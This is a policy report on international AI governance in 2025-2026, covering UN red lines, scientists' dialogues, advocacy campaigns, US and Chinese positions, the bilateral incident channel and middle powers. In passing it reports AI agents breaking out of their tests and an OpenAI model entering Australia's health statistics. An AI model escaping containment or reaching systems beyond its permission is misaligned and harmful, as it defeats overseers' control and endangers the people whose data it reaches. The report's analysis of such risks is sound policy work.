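Xinhua reports that Guterres asked the Security Council for something similar in November. He had already called for common methods of evaluating risks in his opening speech in Geneva, before the safety session, so Finlay's role in that session doesn't explain the request.

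The organisation's chief executive asked for a rule that would restrict several of its own founders.

### Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are invitation-only meetings where a small group of senior scientists and policy experts talk for a few days. Western participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Chinese participants have included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University. Participants don't represent their governments, so they can explore ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to make a concession. Diplomats call such meetings "track two".

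Participants usually end by signing a statement. The first four meetings produced these main requests:

- **Ditchley Park, UK, October 2023.** Governments should register the most capable models, and developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- **Beijing, March 2024.** No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about any of these abilities.
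- **Venice, September 2024.** Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies, and pay for research on ways to verify safety claims.
- **Shanghai, July 2025.** Developers should show that a system is safe before they release it, and countries should agree on limits that they can verify.

Many of these scientists also publish together. Yao and Zhang co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened.

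The first of the Beijing limits closely matches part of a text that ministers issued at the Seoul summit two months later. Their list of abilities that could pose severe risks included a model's ability to replicate and adapt without explicit human approval. The wording is similar enough to suggest a link, but evaluators had been testing models for self-replication since at least 2023, so officials could have got the idea from them. The ministers also described self-replication as a risk, whereas the scientists wanted to prohibit it. China did not sign the ministers' text, although Chinese scientists had helped to write the Beijing one.

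The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a meeting that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025 for more than 100 people from 11 countries. It divides research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them after release.

The earlier statements were mostly requests to governments and companies. The Singapore Consensus added a list of problems that researchers can start on without waiting for a diplomatic agreement. It favours work that rivals have a reason to share, such as better tests for dangerous abilities, which can protect every country. It could also help negotiators later. A post on the OECD's website notes its emphasis on technical "red lines" or "risk thresholds", which inspectors would need to tell whether a model had broken an agreement.

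The government hosting the project could also continue it. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said in February 2026 that a second edition was on the way. But nobody is required to fund the research on the list.

### Two public campaigns

Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*. She became co-chair of the UN Panel some months later. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. They define a red line as a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. They want governments to agree on such bans, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

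The campaign began with more than 200 prominent supporters and 50 organisations. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals. Z.ai signed as a company, but as of the Future of Life Institute's last check, it had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

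The organisers give examples of red lines but don't endorse any, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. This helps them attract support, but it gives sympathetic governments no text to adopt. They did suggest a timetable, but most of its dates have passed.

| What the organisers suggested | What happened |
|---|---|
| Countries endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit, February 2026 | The declaration was voluntary throughout and did not contain the word "safety" |
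| The UN Panel publishes a brief on clear, verifiable red lines | Its first brief, in September, covered misaligned agents and made no recommendations |
| The Global Dialogue puts red lines in its outcome document, July 2026 | The four points of convergence contain no prohibitions |
| A General Assembly resolution or a group of willing states opens the way to treaty talks by the end of 2026 | In late November, Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a broader framework |

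Officials took part in the campaign's events. The organisers report contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries and six workshops in six months. They say the same six concerns came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The organisers see this as possible convergence, but agreeing on a list of concerns is much easier than agreeing on the wording of a ban.

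The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, so opponents can't easily dismiss the statement as partisan.

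Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, took the idea to a panel of officials in New Delhi. According to Digital Watch, he said a petition with 130,000 signatures, apparently this one, showed that political pressure could make a prohibition feasible. The officials had other priorities for the next 12 months. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, rejected a single solution and wanted to catch up in every area. Teo wanted better testing tools. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, wanted lasting institutions, because standards have no effect without an agency that can enforce them. No government has adopted the prohibition.

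### Where did the UN's "red lines" come from?

Ten months after the Global Call began, Guterres made "red lines" one of his four priorities (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The content of his red lines suggests that the campaign did not succeed, although the timing suggests that it did. The table compares his red lines with the campaign's examples and with a list that five civil-society coalitions proposed after the meeting (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Read Out Report*, 2026).

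| Possible limit | Global Call | Five coalitions | Guterres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Killing without human control | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not under "red lines" |
| Major cyberattacks | Yes | No | No |
| AI that copies itself or that people can't shut down | Yes | No | No |
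| Machines making the final decision in justice, healthcare or policing | No | No | Yes |

Guterres did not mention the campaign in the speech, and he presented red lines as a matter of human rights. That April, Global Partners Digital, a London-based human rights group, and five other organisations had asked the Dialogue to prioritise red lines and clear standards for human oversight. Their *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026) is therefore closer to what he said than the Global Call is. But he had described similar aims as "guardrails" in New Delhi in February, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, so perhaps only the term "red lines" was new.

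Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, signed the Global Call and took part in the April submission, so there may be an indirect link. However, the idea was already present at the UN. In their report, the five coalitions cite a 2024 General Assembly resolution as an earlier source for prohibiting AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. The campaign probably made the term "red lines" more familiar to diplomats, but the evidence doesn't show that it put the idea on the UN's agenda.

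Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, came closer to the campaign's position in September. He called for red lines, independent verification and common limits among the countries that host AI companies, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). AI agents had broken out of their tests by then, which gave him a strong reason apart from the campaign. Two weeks later, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

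### Who gets into the room?

Groups that want to influence governments have many meetings to follow. Global Partners Digital had counted more than 50 international AI governance initiatives by October 2023, according to Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*. AI Safety Connect's staff travel to Paris, New York, New Delhi and, next year, Switzerland for its twice-yearly meetings alone. A small group in Lagos or Dhaka would need money for flights, hotels and often visas, with no guarantee of a chance to speak.

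Accreditation was not the main obstacle in Geneva, where outside groups could register and more than 1,000 organisations took part, CADE reports. The five coalitions complained more about what happened around and inside the meeting. They found that women and Indigenous Peoples were not well enough represented, and that outside groups had few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked the organisers for:

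- help with visas, especially for people from poorer countries
- clear confirmation for everyone on the list of speakers
- at least two weeks' notice of changes to a panel
- a way to contribute for people who can't attend or don't get to speak
- a clearer explanation of what those leading each theme are supposed to do

The requests for confirmation and notice suggest that some speakers learned of their role, or of changes to it, very late. Late notice is harder on speakers who need a visa than on those who live in Geneva.

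Written contributions are cheaper, and poorer regions were better represented in them. The Dialogue received more than 1,500 submissions, according to IT-Online. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, write for the Global Network Initiative that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. They add that it is unclear how much the organisers will use the suggestions.

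Events run by civil society don't necessarily bring groups closer to officials. The Global Network Initiative and its partners held their own meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Of the 180 attendees counted in the Initiative's *Report Launch*, 70 came from civil society and only 19, about 11%, came from governments, although the Dialogue's two co-chairs came to speak.

At the New Delhi summit, access depended partly on who could organise an event. AI Safety Connect got two ministers, the head of the OECD and a World Bank vice-president onto one panel, with help from private sponsors. The Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre had launched a project in 2025 to give civil society and academics more influence at the summit, but little of that influence is visible in the result. Global Partners Digital warned afterwards that AI governance was drifting into a void.

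Many groups depend on a few donors. Most of the Future of Life Institute's money comes from a single cryptocurrency donation by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021, worth more than $600 million at the time. This funding protects the institute from pressure by AI companies, but it also lets a group with one main donor outspend coalitions that represent far more people.

Company funding can also create a conflict of interest. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded a report by Faveri and colleagues on making countries' AI rules compatible, a subject in which Google has a commercial interest. The researchers work with a Montreal centre that supports the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The report discloses the funding, and nothing suggests that Google influenced the findings.

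### Present harms or future catastrophe?

Human rights groups and groups worried about catastrophe often want different things from the same meeting. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) stresses that deepfakes and manipulative chatbots are already a reality. The five coalitions want safety to include violence against women and the social effects of AI. The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, deals only with AI more capable than people.

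The groups' red lines overlap considerably on surveillance, weapons and manipulation. The groups disagree more about what should come first and who should decide. The Global Call's organisers would leave scientists and diplomats to define the red lines. Participants at a Geneva session on red lines wanted people affected by AI to help draw them, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

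The split lets a government satisfy some of these groups with easy measures. A country could ban social scoring, announce that it has adopted red lines and do nothing about frontier models. It could also fund research on loss of control while its police continue to use facial recognition. If the groups agreed on a short common list, governments would find it harder to choose only the easy items.

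### Nobody elected them

Critics can object that these groups speak for the public without consulting it. The Global Call invites signatures from people "of significant standing or achievement", and its organisers review each one before publishing it. The list therefore shows whom the organisers could recruit and may not reflect what most people want. Winning a Nobel Prize in chemistry or having a successful acting career also doesn't give someone a mandate to decide how a country should use AI.

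The usual reply is that campaigners can only try to persuade governments, which can easily ignore them, as the red-lines timetable shows. AI companies are unelected too, and their chief executives have briefed the Security Council. If outside groups stayed away, officials would hear mostly from the companies they might regulate. Some campaigns can also point to public support. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement, 64% of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute paid for that survey, so independent polls would be better evidence.

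This reply is convincing as long as the groups only give advice. It is weaker when they have a formal role in the outcome, which some want. Aneja and Gupta propose giving community voices as much legitimacy in the Dialogue as official processes. A group with that status should have to show who chose it, who pays for it and whom it represents.

The same applies to individuals who move between campaigns and official bodies. Ressa and Bengio both signed the Global Call and now lead the UN Panel, which the campaign's organisers hoped would publish a brief on red lines. They may well be the right people for the job, and the Panel has not endorsed the campaign. But the UN doesn't have to publish the interests that members disclose, so outsiders can't see how the Panel deals with such ties.

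## How far do the United States and China accept international bodies?

International bodies can do little about frontier models without the consent of the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers. Both governments take part in some international work on AI and resist the rest. A little game theory makes this pattern easier to follow.

### Two kinds of problem

Suppose countries A and B each have a method for testing AI models. Each would prefer that both use its own method, but would rather share either method than use different ones, because a common method lets each country rely on the other's results. The table gives invented numbers for each country's gains, with A's first in every pair.

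| | B adopts A's method | B keeps its own method |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its own method** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A adopts B's method** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

If A and B have agreed to use A's method, B gets 3 and would get only 1 by returning to its own. B therefore has no reason to break the agreement, and nobody needs to enforce it. An international body only has to help the two sides choose a method and publish the choice. They may still argue over whose method to use. The Network's members faced a similar choice, and their guidance draws heavily on an American draft.

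The race to build more powerful models is a harder problem. Suppose each country can either hold back a dangerous new model until its safeguards are ready or race ahead without them.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A body without enforcement powers can persuade both countries to promise restraint, but each still gains by breaking its promise.

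Verification can change this if the countries face the same choice every year and each starts racing once it catches the other cheating. Suppose they expect the arrangement to last about three years but don't know exactly when it will end. A country that holds back throughout gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. If it cheats and inspectors catch it after one year, it gets 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. If they need two years, it gets 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which is more than it gets by holding back. With these numbers, a country gains from cheating whenever it can hide it for more than half of the period. The penalty for cheating is the other country's return to racing, so no world authority has to impose one.

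This reasoning fails if a one-year lead is enough to win permanently, because the cheater then faces no later penalty. It also fails if a government would rather race than have both sides hold back, perhaps because it expects to win. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for both competition and checks. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that, eleven days before he asked the Security Council for ways to verify commitments, he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

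### The American position

The United States was reluctant to give the UN a central role even before the current administration. In 2024 the Biden administration responded to proposals from the secretary-general's expert advisers with a paper that, according to Devex, dampened the UN's hopes of governing AI. But that year it also drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, so it accepted the UN as a place to agree on general aims.

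The Trump administration let the terms of the UN Panel pass without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. At a Security Council debate the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, the United States had also opposed a larger UN role, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

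Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has stated the policy most often. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that bureaucracies and central control would keep people from AI's benefits by slowing its adoption. In September he told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, add that he did not see worries about control as a reason to pause development, and that he offered allies a share in the technology's benefits.

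Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also makes a security argument. He said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead may help against those attackers, but it doesn't protect anyone from an American developer's own agents, such as the OpenAI model that got into Australia's health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

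The administration is also hostile to international organisations. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 of them, including the climate panel that was a model for the UN Panel. At home he has relied on agreements with companies. In September 2026 the White House reached one with executives of the leading developers, who are to bring in outside auditors. Foreign governments have no part in that agreement or in the voluntary American testing framework.

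But the United States hasn't withdrawn from all international work on AI. It:

- belongs to the Network and has influenced its testing methods
- adheres to the OECD Principles, and several of its developers answer the Hiroshima questionnaire
- endorsed the New Delhi declaration, after refusing to sign the one in Paris
- holds talks on AI with China

None of this lets foreign officials give orders to American companies. The United States accepts international bodies that compare methods or collect information, which resembles choosing a common test. It rejects any body that might decide when a developer must hold back.

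### China's position

China says it wants the UN to lead on governing AI. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, China supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also called for equal rights to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups of countries. On 28 September 2026 its foreign ministry repeated that the UN should have the central role and said that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua.

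The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, but China doesn't appear to have offered foreign inspectors access to its developers' unreleased models. Such access would be a much better test of its position than a speech in favour of the UN.

China has also promoted an organisation of its own. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. It would help developing countries use AI and bring countries' rules and technical standards closer together. By September 2026 a reporter at the foreign ministry was calling it recently established, in a question quoted by the Russian state agency Sputnik. A Shanghai headquarters would give China more influence than it has over a UN office in Geneva or New York. China could reply that the organisation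 is a practical supplement to the UN, and that Western countries have formed many groups of their own.

China has an association for safety research, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it presented around the Paris summit in February 2025. The association brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, and represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes. It is much less of a central testing laboratory than Britain's institute. It isn't in the Network and has little prospect of joining while the American member says it takes part to "counter authoritarian influence".

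Critics have several reasons to doubt China's motives. China is strong in the General Assembly, where it often works with the large bloc of developing countries. Limits on the most advanced models would at first restrict American companies more than Chinese ones, which are some months behind. Lim and Kok note that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. They also report that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The method, distillation, trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

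China called the accusation groundless and has blamed the United States for dividing the world. Asked in November about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should build closed, exclusive circles around it, according to China News Service. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem.

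American chip policy partly supports this complaint. Bessent said the H200, which he called a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy from Nvidia under licence. The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese users. These controls may slow China, but it did not agree to them, so it has little reason to accept further limits in return.

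China's record at home is mixed. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, which is more than American federal law requires. But the rules are mostly about political content, and none of the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's latest scorecard had published a framework for severe risks. China may sincerely want to avoid a disaster while also wanting rules that help it catch up, just as the United States may want safety while also wanting to keep its lead.

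### What they agreed on in September

The two governments had already tried an official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but held no second round. The new attempt began in New York on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The meeting was mainly about trade, but the teams also had "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

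Trump and Xi agreed to establish an AI communication channel during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Each government published its own statement the next day. The table takes the US version from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese version from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

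| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
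| Who answers, and how fast | Not stated | Not stated |

The different names probably matter less than they seem to. Trump wants American documents to use "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. But if an American official later took the term to mean only the most powerful systems, the two sides would have different ideas of what to report.

In November, Bessent added details that are in neither text. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the Chinese summary doesn't list these subjects. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without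 common criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, identifies the same gaps. It cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said time had been short and the two sides had left specific problems for November. The commentary lists what they should settle: what makes a risk "major", which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. A penalty for not reporting would go well beyond anything in the two statements.

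Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company broke into an American hospital. The Chinese government could warn Washington only if it knew about the break-in, and even the company might not know. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI didn't know at first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked a key element, the involvement of companies.

Earlier crisis lines between the two countries also have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about an AI channel. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries don't need to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident could then help each side work out what the other had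 intended.

### Did the November exchange take place?

On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred the question to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. At the summit, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI regulation. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese account of their meeting.

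After returning to Washington, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said they had agreed that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", which is narrower because it would not cover a small drone strike, for example. The agreement may go further than the one Xi and Joe Biden reached in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but how much further is unclear without a common text.

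Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue by early December. If the leaders' meeting was the promised exchange, the two governments kept to the date but didn't publish any of the missing details about the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Do bilateral deals bypass international bodies?

At the briefing on 28 September, the reporter who mentioned the Shanghai organisation also asked whether the new channel reflected American thinking more than Chinese, and whether it was enough for a global framework. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, didn't answer either question directly and repeated that the UN was the main channel. The questions were reasonable, because China had previously favoured broader rules and has now joined a narrow arrangement outside the UN.

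There is a strong case that a bilateral arrangement between the United States and China for handling incidents would bypass other countries. A warning between Washington and Beijing would do nothing for victims elsewhere, such as in Australia. If the two governments decide privately which incidents are serious, other countries could learn of a dangerous model late or not at all. They would also have no say in a definition of serious incidents that might later become the world standard.

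A bilateral deal can also lead to a wider one. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries negotiated changes to the text, and the treaty opened for signature the next year. But other nuclear agreements between the two countries never expanded in this way.

Countries can also start with a universal system. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, they adopted a convention that requires early warning of accidents whose radiation could cross borders. Nuclear accidents were easier to define than AI incidents are, but the speed suggests that the main obstacle to a universal AI warning system may be political.

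The September deal leaves enough undefined for international bodies to be useful. American and Chinese officials could use the OECD's severity scale instead of inventing their own, publish their criteria for alerts, and share relevant warnings with other governments. None of these steps would require either country to slow development or reveal how a model works. If the criteria stay secret, others will find it much harder to build on them.

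### What can other countries do?

In AI, a middle power is a country that has wealth, technical skill or a useful market but does not control a leading developer. Examples include Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore. These countries have done much of the practical coordination work so far, from the Hiroshima process to the Network's joint tests. Some have also formed political coalitions, such as the group of leaders who signed France's Paris Call for AI Security.

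They have several kinds of leverage over developers based elsewhere:

- **Markets.** In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.
- **Supplies.** A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need.
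- **Sites and electricity.** A country that hosts a developer's data centre could set conditions on what the company trains or runs there.
- **Expertise.** Britain's institute has found flaws that developers wanted to fix, which gives them a reason to let it test their models.

Restricting market access is the easiest form of pressure to use, but it works best on products. When Italy acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company said it didn't operate in Italy and European law didn't apply to it. Italy could block the app but not the copies of the model that people had already downloaded. A sales ban also does little about an agent that escapes during development, although the possible European investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may show whether EU law applies to such cases.

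Companies and their governments can push back too. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. A middle power that withheld essential supplies could expect a stronger reaction, and would hurt its own exporters. The United States has been more active in using these supplies as leverage, pressing the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.

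Middle powers would be harder to pressure if they acted together. They could fairly easily sustain an agreement to require the same test or incident report as a condition of sale, because companies would prefer one set of requirements and each government could use the others' results. Stricter conditions would be harder to sustain, because a country that dropped them might attract the data centres and investment that its partners had turned away.

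Britain will take AI safety to a larger group, the G20, when it assumes the presidency in 2027. According to Borenstein and Peltz, Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that Britain would make control of AI central to the group's discussions and seek a single set of global standards for safe development. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so agreement there would be worth more than another declaration by countries that already agree. But the group works by consensus, so either country could block the text, and Britain would then have to choose between weaker wording and a stronger agreement among fewer countries.
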